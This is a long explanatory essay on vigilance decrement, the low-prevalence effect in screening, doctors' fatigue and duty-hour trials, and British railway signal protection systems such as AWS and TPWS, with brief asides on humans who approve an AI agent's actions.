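The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. A higher c means the watcher is more reluctant to report.

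Suppose a watcher begins with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. The z-scores of these rates are 0.99 and −0.99, so sensitivity is 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2, and the criterion is 0. An hour later, hits have fallen to 69% and false alarms to 7%, with z-scores of 0.50 and −1.48. Sensitivity is 0.50 + 1.48, still about 2, but the criterion has risen to about 0.5. The watcher can distinguish signals as well as before, but misses almost twice as many because they have become more reluctant to report them.

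Hits could fall to 69% in other ways too:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, less able to tell signals apart | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, paying no attention 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Someone who recorded only hits would see no difference between the last three rows. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticizes current vigilance research for relying largely on single measures of this kind. Even with false alarms included, the bottom row is hard to interpret, because a daydreaming person reports nothing and the formulas count this as a mixture of reluctance and lower sensitivity.

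Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes occurs. That year, researchers attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion in one experiment and to lower sensitivity in another. By the late 1970s, most of the evidence favoured the stricter criterion. But in 1995, See and colleagues analysed 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of the conditions tested.

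Thomson and colleagues objected that many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make hardly any false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall. As people grow more reluctant to report a target, only their hits drop, and the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. They tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they included decoys, words for creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and decoys alone, reluctance still grew over time but sensitivity no longer fell.

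Newer experiments vary the strength of the signals so that researchers can estimate lapses of attention separately. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first such experiment found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Later studies of this kind found only the stricter criterion and the lapses to be robust. Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity may fall in some kinds of watch. Some earlier work found such a loss mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each with a standard held in memory.

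### Why performance declines

One explanation for the decline is that watching is hard work and drains a limited mental resource. Some studies do find a steeper decline when the task is more demanding, and lack of sleep also makes it worse. A rival explanation is that the work is so dull that the mind wanders. People do report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and in some experiments they did worse on an easy task than when doing two tasks at once. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that found a pronounced decline under both light and heavy mental loads but none at a moderate load, though that result hasn't always replicated.

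Others see the decline as a reasonable adjustment. On the opportunity-cost account, people weigh, often unconsciously, the value of continuing to watch against the value of doing or thinking about something else. A related idea is that people at first expect too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea.

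The watcher in the example shows why such an adjustment can make sense. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 events are signals. At the start of the watch, the watcher makes about 158 false alarms and misses one or two signals. Later there are only about 69 false alarms and about three misses, so total errors have fallen by more than half. That would be an improvement if all errors mattered equally, but on a submarine patrol a false alarm is much less serious than a missed submarine.

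Reasonable adjustment would explain the stricter criterion, and mind-wandering would explain the lapses. The recent results therefore favour these two explanations over depletion, though they don't exclude it. Depletion alone also doesn't easily explain why a telephone call revived Mackworth's participants at once. One theory proposes that the brain keeps a reserve of energy for short bursts, which could account for the quick recovery, but there is little direct evidence for this in vigilance tasks. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

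The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement arises largely because experimenters impose dull watches on people. Hemmerich and colleagues mention one study in which people inspected mammograms, where a miss could have serious consequences, and their sensitivity did not decline over time. But drivers of automated cars do become worse at noticing critical events, even in realistic conditions. Finding out whether detection falls over a particular job, such as a long session of approving an AI agent's actions, therefore requires measuring it in that job.

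### When targets are rare

Someone checking X-ray images of luggage has an advantage over Mackworth's participants. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a screening image stays in view until the person moves on. A moment's inattention should therefore matter less, but the rarity of targets still causes misses.

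In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later experiments have found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions, signs of cancer in mammograms and weapons in simulated baggage.

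Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis. Few of the experiments made targets rarer than 1%, although real threats in baggage are much rarer than that.

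Rarity also makes people stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) describes studies in which people looked directly at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare, and answered sooner that there was nothing to find. So a screener can miss a knife by looking at it and dismissing it, or by moving on to the next bag before looking at it.

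Mackworth found that telling people how well they were doing reduced the vigilance decrement. In searches for rare targets, however, Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that an empty image was empty, which keeps reminding people that targets are rare. Experiments with constant feedback may therefore make the problem look larger than it is in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

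### Shifts, breaks and false threats at the airport

US airport security officers are susceptible to the low-prevalence effect, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes. It is harder to say how much the effect contributes to their misses at work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners but does not compare it with the same screeners' miss rate for common targets.

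The simplest way to keep attention from lapsing on a long watch is to shorten the watch. Mackworth's results led the Royal Air Force to cut the length of radar duty, and later experiments also found that rest at least partly restores vigilance. With short shifts, people get relief without first having to notice that their attention is slipping. Short shifts probably help much less with the problem of rare targets, because nearly all bags are harmless and a screener who returns from a break still expects the next one to be.

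Threat image projection deals with the rarity of threats more directly. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that the threat was false. If the screener passes the bag, a message says they missed one. Managers also get a hit rate for each screener, which they could not calculate from real threats because nobody knows how many go undetected.

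Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect more hits. If a share p of bags contains a threat, and a miss counts the same as a false alarm, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] ÷ d′

For a screener with a sensitivity of 2 and threats in 1% of bags, the best criterion is about 2.3. The screener would then catch only about 10% of threats, with false alarms on about 0.05% of harmless bags. If projected images raised the share of bags with threats to 10%, the best criterion would drop to about 1.1. The screener would catch about 46% of threats, but false alarms would rise to nearly 2% of harmless bags. Real screeners don't follow this formula exactly, and they know that a miss is worse than a false alarm. But the formula shows how projected images can raise the hit rate without making anyone better at recognising a weapon, and why they bring more false alarms.

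Experiments have produced the same trade-off. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, according to the 2017 paper on individual differences. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. This method inserted short bursts of images with common targets and feedback into long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. Forcing people to slow down did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Two searchers who both expect to find nothing are likely to miss many of the same targets, so their checks are far from independent.

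Other results are mixed. The 2026 paper on probe trials reports that they reduce the effect, which it describes as generally stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) tested inserted catch trials, which resemble projected threats, and found no improvement in sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Catch trials may still be useful, since double screening is a demanding comparison and requires a second person's time. In another experiment, reported by Caruso and colleagues, researchers told people that they had missed targets in images that contained none. This made them more willing to report targets and improved detection, which suggests that believing one is missing targets contributes to the improvement.

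All of this evidence comes from laboratories or medical screening, so it supports the principle behind projection but doesn't show how many more real weapons screeners find because of it. The choice of false threats probably matters too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people prioritised targets by how common or how well rewarded they were, and frequency had the stronger influence. A screener who keeps seeing projected guns may get better at catching guns but not a kind of bomb that the software never shows.

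The extra false alarms are easier to accept at an airport than in a hospital, because a false alarm at a checkpoint usually means someone searches a bag, while one in breast screening can mean calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

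## Doctors on long shifts: fatigue and the ability to judge it

Radar operators on short watches get relief even if they haven't noticed their attention slipping. Doctors in training have traditionally had no such relief. In American teaching hospitals, interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) regularly worked 24 hours or more at a stretch, and it was largely up to them to notice when they were too tired to work safely.

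In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) tested a shorter schedule for interns in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Each intern spent three weeks on the traditional schedule in one unit and three weeks on the shorter schedule in the other, and the pairing of units with schedules was random.

Doctors employed as observers followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in all. Nurses also searched patients' charts for errors, and the researchers collected staff reports and computer alerts. The observers inevitably knew which schedule an intern was on, so two other doctors who did not know classified each incident. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or could easily have done so.

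| | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Interns sharing the work | 3 | 4 |
| Scheduled hours per week | 77–81 | 60–63 |
| Longest scheduled stretch | 34 hours | about 16 hours |
| Interns' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| – caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| – reached the patient without detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| – harmed the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |

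Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The difference in harmful errors could easily have been due to chance, and death rates in the units did not differ significantly. The largest gap was in diagnostic errors, which were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule, but that figure is based on just 24 diagnostic errors on that schedule and three on the other. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* mistakenly gives the 5.6 figure for all errors.

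On both schedules, other people caught about half of the interns' serious errors in time. One intern reported that a patient's fluid intake and output were almost balanced, with a surplus of 20 millilitres. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for another assessment. A senior doctor redid the sum and found a surplus of 2,000 millilitres.

The shorter schedule cut interns' work by nearly 20 hours a week and gave them almost an hour more sleep a day. A companion study of 20 interns, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004), showed that they also had fewer lapses of attention. But the new schedule added a fourth intern, so the trial can't fully separate the benefit of sleep from the benefit of an extra doctor.

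### Why trying harder does not keep people alert

The interns had good reason to be careful, since their patients were critically ill and a doctor was watching them work. Laboratory experiments help explain why this wasn't enough.

In 2003, the sleep researcher Hans Van Dongen and his colleagues published an experiment in which healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. Every two hours during the day, they took a test of how quickly they responded to a signal, with responses slower than half a second counted as lapses. By the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses a day and the four-hour group 70, according to *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007). Lapses kept increasing in both groups during the second week, but did not increase reliably in the eight-hour group.

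Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness, by contrast, rose after the first short nights and then increased only slightly. The four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings, although the four-hour group performed worse. According to *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a summary by the scheduling company Soon, the six-hour group had as many lapses after two weeks as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour group had as many as people who had missed two. Yet their sleepiness ratings had risen by only about one point, compared with more than two points in people kept awake for three days.

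Someone who has slept badly for two weeks may therefore feel about as tired as in the first week but perform worse. They may also have forgotten what being fully alert feels like, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

According to Banks and Dinges, researchers think these lapses are microsleeps, brief intrusions of sleep that can last from half a second to more than ten seconds. Even a doctor who has resolved to concentrate can't do so during a microsleep.

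The evidence is less clear that moderate sleep loss keeps making people worse. In a similar experiment by Belenky and colleagues, people who had five or seven hours in bed became slower at first and then seemed to level off. Only those limited to three hours declined steadily throughout the week. Neither experiment suggests that people adapt to short nights and return to normal.

### Noticing errors after too little sleep

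People who have missed a night's sleep seem to know that they are performing worse. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 people to stay awake for a night or sleep normally. The next day, the participants took five short tests on three occasions and rated their performance after each test. Rested participants gave ratings at or above the midpoint of all participants' ratings 68% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had stayed awake.

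However, individuals' ratings were a poor guide to how well they had done. The researchers divided both the scores and the self-ratings into upper and lower halves, then checked how often a person was in the same half for both. The two matched 55% of the time in the sleepless group and 59% in the rested group, when guessing would give about 50%. Sleep loss made little difference, perhaps because even the rested group did only slightly better than guessing. The participants had not been asked to compare themselves with others, so the test may understate how well they could judge their own performance.

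Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*, reviewed 28 studies and found that sleep loss had no consistent effect on people's ability to rate their overall performance. The studies more consistently found that sleep loss impaired how people responded to individual errors.

Much of that evidence comes from the error-related negativity, a brain signal that appears soon after an error. In one experiment described in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a night without sleep weakened this signal even on easy trials, where people made no more errors than usual. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* (Chmiel and Nadobnik, 2026) reviewed 82 studies and repeatedly found altered brain responses in people whose performance had declined only modestly. Most of these studies tested small groups of healthy young adults.

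Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, also asked people to report their errors, because a weaker signal doesn't necessarily mean that people notice fewer of them. The 27 people who had slept too little for several nights noticed fewer of their errors and took longer to notice them. The 14 people who had missed a whole night showed no such change. The second group was small, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but it fits Van Dongen's finding that people find the effects of repeated short nights particularly hard to judge in themselves.

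Sleep loss can also affect how often people correct their own errors. Hsieh, Cheng and Tsai (2007), in *Immediate error correction process following sleep deprivation*, told 16 students to correct any error as soon as they noticed it. After a night without sleep, the students corrected a smaller share of their errors, but only with one type of display.

Even a modest decline in self-checking matters when people are also making more errors. Suppose a rested doctor makes 100 errors and overlooks 20% of them, leaving 20 for someone else to catch. If fatigue raises the number of errors to 136 and the share overlooked to 30%, about 41 are left, which is about twice as many even though the doctor made only about a third more errors.

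### Why large trials found no clear harm from longer shifts

Public concern about doctors' hours in the United States grew after Libby Zion died in 1984 in the care of tired trainee doctors at a Manhattan hospital. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* traces the rules that followed. New York State began restricting trainees' hours in 1989. In 2003, the national body that accredits training programmes set limits of 80 hours a week and 30 hours at a stretch, and in 2011 it cut the longest shift for interns to 16 hours.

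Two large trials then tested whether relaxing the rules would harm patients. In both, researchers randomly assigned whole training programmes to either the existing limits or flexible ones, which allowed longer shifts and less time off between them. All programmes kept the 80-hour week.

The FIRST trial covered 117 general surgery programmes. Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) reported its results in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*. Within 30 days, 9.1% of patients in the flexible programmes had died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% in the others.

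The iCOMPARE trial covered 63 internal medicine programmes. Its main outcome, as described in the protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, was death within 30 days. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber and colleagues, 2019) reports that between the year before the trial and the trial year, the death rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in programmes with flexible duty-hour rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% in those with standard rules. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the flexible rules if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. The flexible rules narrowly met this test, as the upper limit for the disadvantage was 0.93 points.

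A smaller disadvantage is still possible. Suppose that 12% of patients die within 30 days and that trainees' errors cause one in 50 of those deaths. If longer shifts increased fatal errors by 36%, about nine more patients in every 10,000 would die, a rise of 0.09 percentage points that iCOMPARE could not have detected. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* makes the general point that researchers should distinguish harmless errors from preventable harm and deaths. Landrigan's results and those of the two large trials can both be right, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors stop many errors and patients survive many others.

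The trials also compared schedules that differed less than Landrigan's did. In *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine*, Basner and colleagues (2019) measured the sleep of interns in the iCOMPARE trial. Those in flexible programmes averaged 6.85 hours a day and those in standard programmes 7.03, a difference of about 11 minutes, whereas Landrigan's interns had gained almost an hour. When both groups sleep nearly the same amount, a trial can help hospitals judge whether a rule is worth having, but it provides little evidence about the danger of losing sleep.

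Another explanation is that shorter shifts mean more handovers, and the doctor taking over may not know something the departing doctor knew. In FIRST, 46% of trainees under the standard rules reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. Landrigan and colleagues had tried to prevent the loss of information with a written template and an hour of overlap between shifts. Errors fell in their study even though interns never fully adopted the template and those on the night shift often did not know details of the history of patients admitted during the day.

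Workload may matter even more. In 2020, Landrigan and a larger team published *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, a trial in six children's intensive care units. This time trainees made serious errors more often on the shorter schedule, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. But each trainee on that schedule looked after more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this, the increase disappeared. A hospital that shortens shifts without adding staff may make its doctors less tired but give each of them too many patients.

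Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* combined 25 studies and found that the odds of death within 30 days were about 11% lower after hospitals shortened shifts. When the researchers left out studies lasting more than five years, the link disappeared outside surgery. Medical care improves for many reasons over such long periods, so other changes may explain the lower death rates. The two randomised trials in the analysis showed no significant effect. Limits of 16 hours or less were still associated with lower death rates, which is a reason not to rule out a benefit.

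After the FIRST trial results, the accrediting body let interns work 24-hour shifts again from 2017, with up to four more hours for handovers and teaching.

### Hungry judges and ego depletion

Two psychological claims that seem to support the idea that people's judgement gets worse over a day have much weaker evidence behind them than their fame suggests.

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. At the start of each session, judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners. The share fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then defaulted to the easier choice of refusing. The researchers did not measure the judges' tiredness or hunger.

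The order of the cases may explain much of the pattern. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners were less likely to win parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers.

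Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, also pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly short ones at the end of a session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce part of the drop in favourable rulings. The size of the drop is also a reason for doubt, because if hunger had such a strong effect, people would notice it every day in schools, courts and hospitals.

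Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the original experiment, from Baumeister and colleagues' *Ego Depletion* (1998), some students had to eat radishes while sitting near fresh chocolate biscuits. They then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students allowed to eat the biscuits kept going for about 19. Many later studies seemed to confirm the theory, but journals are more likely to publish positive results.

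Large replications, with their methods fixed in advance, found little or no effect. Hagger and colleagues (2016) combined results from more than 2,100 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the first task had not been demanding enough. Vohs and colleagues (2021) then tested more than 3,500 people in 36 laboratories, using procedures chosen with the help of experts on the theory. The effect was 0.06, again indistinguishable from zero. Dang and colleagues (2021) did detect an effect, of about 0.1. Even if that figure is right, a depleted person would do worse than a fresh one only about 53 times in 100.

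### Fatigue from mental work

These failures don't show that mental work never tires people. In most ego depletion experiments, the first task lasted only minutes, but people often get worse at detecting things during a long watch, and typists in an earlier experiment left more errors after two hours.

Long tasks may affect self-checking too. In *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015) compared 20 people who did a monotonous reaction test for an hour with 21 who did not. The error-related negativity, a brain response to mistakes, was weaker in the tired group, though this does not directly show that they noticed fewer errors.

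Studies of real medical decisions conflict. Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied nurses on a Scottish telephone helpline. The longer the nurses had gone without a break, the more often they took the cautious option of sending callers to another health professional the same day. Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a stricter test on a similar Swedish service. They fixed their analysis in advance and used calls that reached nurses more or less at random, which avoids the problem with the order of the parole cases. They found strong evidence against the predicted effects of decision fatigue.

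Prolonged attention to a monotonous task can impair performance, and lost sleep certainly does. The evidence that a few acts of self-control or a series of ordinary decisions use up a person's judgement is much weaker. For a doctor 25 hours into a shift, lost sleep is therefore a bigger worry than the number of decisions made.

### Hour limits and self-declared fitness

Hospitals can limit hours by rule or ask doctors to say when they are too tired to work. New Zealand has limited junior doctors to 72 hours a week since 1985, and the European Union's 48-hour limit has covered doctors in training since 2000. Both limits apply regardless of how tired a doctor feels.

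Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people are consistently more impaired by lost sleep than others. A single limit on shift length will therefore stop some doctors who could safely continue and come too late for others. Letting doctors declare when they are too tired to work could in principle be more precise, but each doctor would need to know which group they belong to. Sleepiness ratings are a poor guide to this because they level off while lapses increase.

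Knowing one's limit may not be enough either. Research by Gander and colleagues, described in *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, found that doctors who worked longer at a stretch than they considered safe were more likely to report errors. A conscientious doctor has a reason to stay, because admitting to being too tired leaves colleagues with more work.

Limits on working hours don't limit time awake. A doctor who gets up at 7 a.m. and starts a 16-hour shift at 9 p.m. will have been awake for 30 hours when it ends, unless they sleep during the afternoon. New limits also don't always lead to more sleep. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* describes a study of American trainees in paediatrics whose sleep and working hours did not change significantly after new limits came in.

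Limits on work hours also take time to administer. *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, a statement by teachers of emergency medicine, criticizes the requirement that trainees log their hours and explain in writing why they stayed late with a sick patient. The teachers fear this encourages a "clock punching" attitude and weakens doctors' sense of personal responsibility.

Limits on working hours can be combined with self-assessment. American airline rules limit how long pilots may be on duty and also require them to declare themselves fit before a flight. Hospitals could let doctors stop early if they feel unsafe, but not work past the limit because they feel fine. A tired doctor's request to stop deserves more trust than their assurance that they can carry on. Whether a doctor stops early or at the limit, the hospital needs another doctor with enough time to take over the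 patients.

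## Train drivers: from warnings to automatic braking

A well-rested train driver can still miss a red signal and drive past it. Railway staff call this a signal passed at danger, or SPAD, and railways have been adding outside checks against it for more than a century.

A driver can't wait for the red light to come into view before braking. A train travelling at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a needs a distance of

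d = v² / 2a

A train that slows by 1.2 metres per second every second needs about 130 metres to stop from 40 mph, but about 1,300 metres from 125 mph. Signals on busy British lines therefore warn drivers in stages. A driver approaching a red signal first passes a double yellow, then a single yellow, and should be braking long before the red.

### Checks that the driver is awake

The oldest of these devices, the dead man's handle, is meant to stop the train if the driver collapses. The driver has to keep pressure on a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the pressure stops. It doesn't help if the driver is awake but looking the wrong way, and it doesn't always detect a collapse. In 2003, a train derailed on a curve at Waterfall in New South Wales, killing the driver and six passengers. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had probably had a heart attack and that the weight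 of his legs had held the pedal in place.

A vigilance device requires an action instead of steady pressure. In many British cabs, an alarm sounds after about a minute in which the driver has not moved a control, and the driver has a few seconds to release the pedal and press it again before the brakes come on. A driver who has collapsed can't do this, but a drowsy driver who has done it thousands of times may manage it with very little attention. The action is also unrelated to signals, so a driver can perform it correctly while passing a red one.

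### A horn the driver must cancel

The Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British Railways began installing widely in the 1950s, alerts drivers to the signal ahead. Magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before the signal, trigger a bell in the cab if the signal is green. If it is yellow, double yellow or red, they trigger a horn, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within two or three seconds. Pressing the button silences the horn, cancels the braking and turns a small dial yellow and black to remind the driver that they have accepted a warning.

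AWS therefore stops the train if the driver does nothing, but a driver who presses the button gets only a warning. The equipment can't detect whether the driver looked at the signal first.

The horn is also ambiguous. It sounds the same for a double yellow, which may require only gentle braking, as for a red, and it also sounds for some speed restrictions. On a busy line, a driver following another train may hear it at many signals in a row and have good reason to keep moving each time.

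A driver who hears 60 horns a shift and works 200 shifts a year would press the button 12,000 times a year, and almost always nothing bad would follow. If 20,000 drivers have 300 SPADs (signals passed at danger) a year between them, roughly the British rate in recent decades, the average driver has one every 67 years. Under these conditions, pressing the button becomes part of the skill of driving, like changing gear in a car, and drivers can do it without thinking about the signal. Hospital staff who override alerts and programmers who approve a stream of prompts can fall into the same habit.

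Telling drivers to take each horn seriously relies on their attention, but the horn was supposed to cover for lapses in that attention. The misses of AWS are far from independent of the driver's, because a preoccupied driver is more likely both to overlook the signal and to cancel the horn without thinking.

The horn is still useful because it alerts drivers who are looking down, and many who overlooked a yellow signal must have braked because of it. The accident at Southall showed the danger of running a train without it.

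### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a double yellow, a single yellow and a red signal at Southall, west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died.

The official inquiry, led by the engineer and barrister John Uff, found that the immediate cause was the driver's failure to respond to the two yellow signals. He braked when he saw the red, far too late at that speed. He had told police he had been putting things in his bag.

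AWS was not working in the cab because staff had isolated it after a fault, but the train had stayed in normal service. Uff criticised the operator, Great Western Trains, for failing to maintain the equipment, and Railtrack, which then owned the track and signals, for having no rules to stop trains from running normally without AWS. A driver used to hearing a horn at every yellow signal may assume that silence means the line is clear, even after being told that the horn is off. That would be an omission error of the kind seen in automation bias, though nobody can establish that it happened here.

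The train also carried a stronger system, automatic train protection (ATP), which Great Western was trying out on that line. ATP continuously calculates a train's maximum safe speed and brakes if the train exceeds it. It was switched off that day, but would have stopped the train if it had been on.

The inquiry found that the driver had missed two signals, the warning system was out of order, and nobody had turned on the automatic braking system. Great Western was allowed to run the train without either system working, so the driver's own checking was the only safeguard left.

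### Ladbroke Grove, 1999

Two years later, a few miles along the same line, a Thames Trains service leaving Paddington passed signal SN109 at red and collided head-on with a high-speed train. The crash, on 5 October 1999, killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

This time AWS was working. The train's data recorder showed that the driver cancelled the horn at SN109 and kept going. He died in the crash, so Lord Cullen's inquiry had to infer what he was thinking. It concluded that he probably believed the signal allowed him to proceed. SN109 was hard to see among the bridges and overhead wires, and low sunlight from behind him was shining on the lenses, which may have made an unlit yellow look lit.

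If he did take the red for a yellow, the horn could not have corrected him, because it sounds the same for both. He had already heard it at the previous signal, which really was yellow. Cancelling it at SN109 would then have been the right response to the signal he thought he saw. In the terms used earlier, his error would have been a mistake rather than a slip.

Cullen examined much more than the driver's actions. The driver had qualified less than two weeks before the crash, and the inquiry found serious faults in his training. Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years, and Railtrack had not dealt with the problem. The train had no system that would brake it at a red signal once the driver had pressed the button. Thames Trains had decided against fitting ATP after a study found that the costs outweighed the benefits.

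### How the brakes came to act on their own

By the time of Ladbroke Grove, Britain had already chosen the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), a cheaper device than ATP. TPWS has no button that lets the driver prevent the stop. Its transmitters, at two places on the track, switch on when the signal is red.

One pair sits at the signal. If a train passes over it, the emergency brakes come on. This stops a slow train in time, because there is usually a safety margin of about 180 metres between the signal and the point where a collision could occur, and a train at 40 mph can stop in about 130 metres.

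Faster trains need an earlier check, so another pair of transmitters sits some distance before the signal. The first starts a timer on the train that runs for about one second. If the train reaches the second transmitter before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. Engineers set the speed limit by choosing the distance between the transmitters. A gap of 18 metres, for example, sets it at about 18 metres per second, or 40 mph.

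The distance available also limits what TPWS can do. If the speed check is 350 metres before the signal and the margin beyond is 180, a train has 530 metres in which to stop. With the braking rate used above, it can do so from

v = √(2 × 1.2 × 530) ≈ 36 metres per second

or about 80 mph. A train at 125 mph would still be moving quickly when it reached the danger point. TPWS would therefore very probably have prevented Ladbroke Grove, where the train passed the signal at roughly 40 mph, but not Southall. Extra transmitters further back, known as TPWS+, raise the speed at which it can stop a train.

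| Check | When the brakes come on | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Dead man's handle | The driver lets go | An alert driver who misses a signal; sometimes a collapsed one |
| Vigilance device | The driver does not answer a periodic alarm | A driver who answers out of habit |
| AWS | The driver does not cancel the horn | A driver who cancels out of habit, or misreads the signal |
| TPWS | The train approaches a red too fast, or passes it | Very fast trains; signals without transmitters |
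| ATP | The train exceeds a continuously calculated safe speed | Slippery rails; equipment that staff have switched off |

Railway Gazette reported in May 2000 that the main recommendation of a review by Sir David Davies was to go ahead with TPWS at 12,000 critical signals and hazardous speed restrictions by the end of 2002. Regulations made in 1999 required ATP where it was reasonably practical and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament.

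### What TPWS did to the risk

Before installation, Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of accidents caused by SPADs, at about 20% of the cost of ATP. The minister's answer in Hansard gives an industry forecast of more than 80%. The two figures have different bases, because the higher one is a share of only the risk that ATP could prevent.

Afterwards, the industry estimated that the risk from SPADs had fallen by 80% to 90% from its March 2001 level. The number of SPADs fell much less, from more than 400 a year to around 300. If total risk fell by 85% and the number of SPADs by 30%, the average SPAD became about 79% less dangerous (0.15 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.21). Drivers still missed signals, but their trains usually stopped before reaching anything, as you would expect with automatic braking.

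The fall in risk depends partly on how analysts model it. Serious SPAD collisions are so rare that a few years without one prove little, so analysts score each SPAD by how bad it could have been. By design, a SPAD that TPWS stops in time gets a low score. In the same years, railways also improved driver training, moved or altered badly placed signals and withdrew old carriages that crumpled easily. The official figures can't show how much of the fall is due to TPWS alone, although the large drop in danger per SPAD suggests that much of it was.

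They are also somewhat reassuring about automation bias. If drivers had begun to rely on TPWS to stop them at red signals, SPADs should have risen, but they fell. Better training could have hidden a small increase in carelessness. But drivers have little reason to rely on TPWS, because a TPWS stop is embarrassing and leads to an investigation, whereas they can cancel a horn without penalty.

### Ways round an enforced stop

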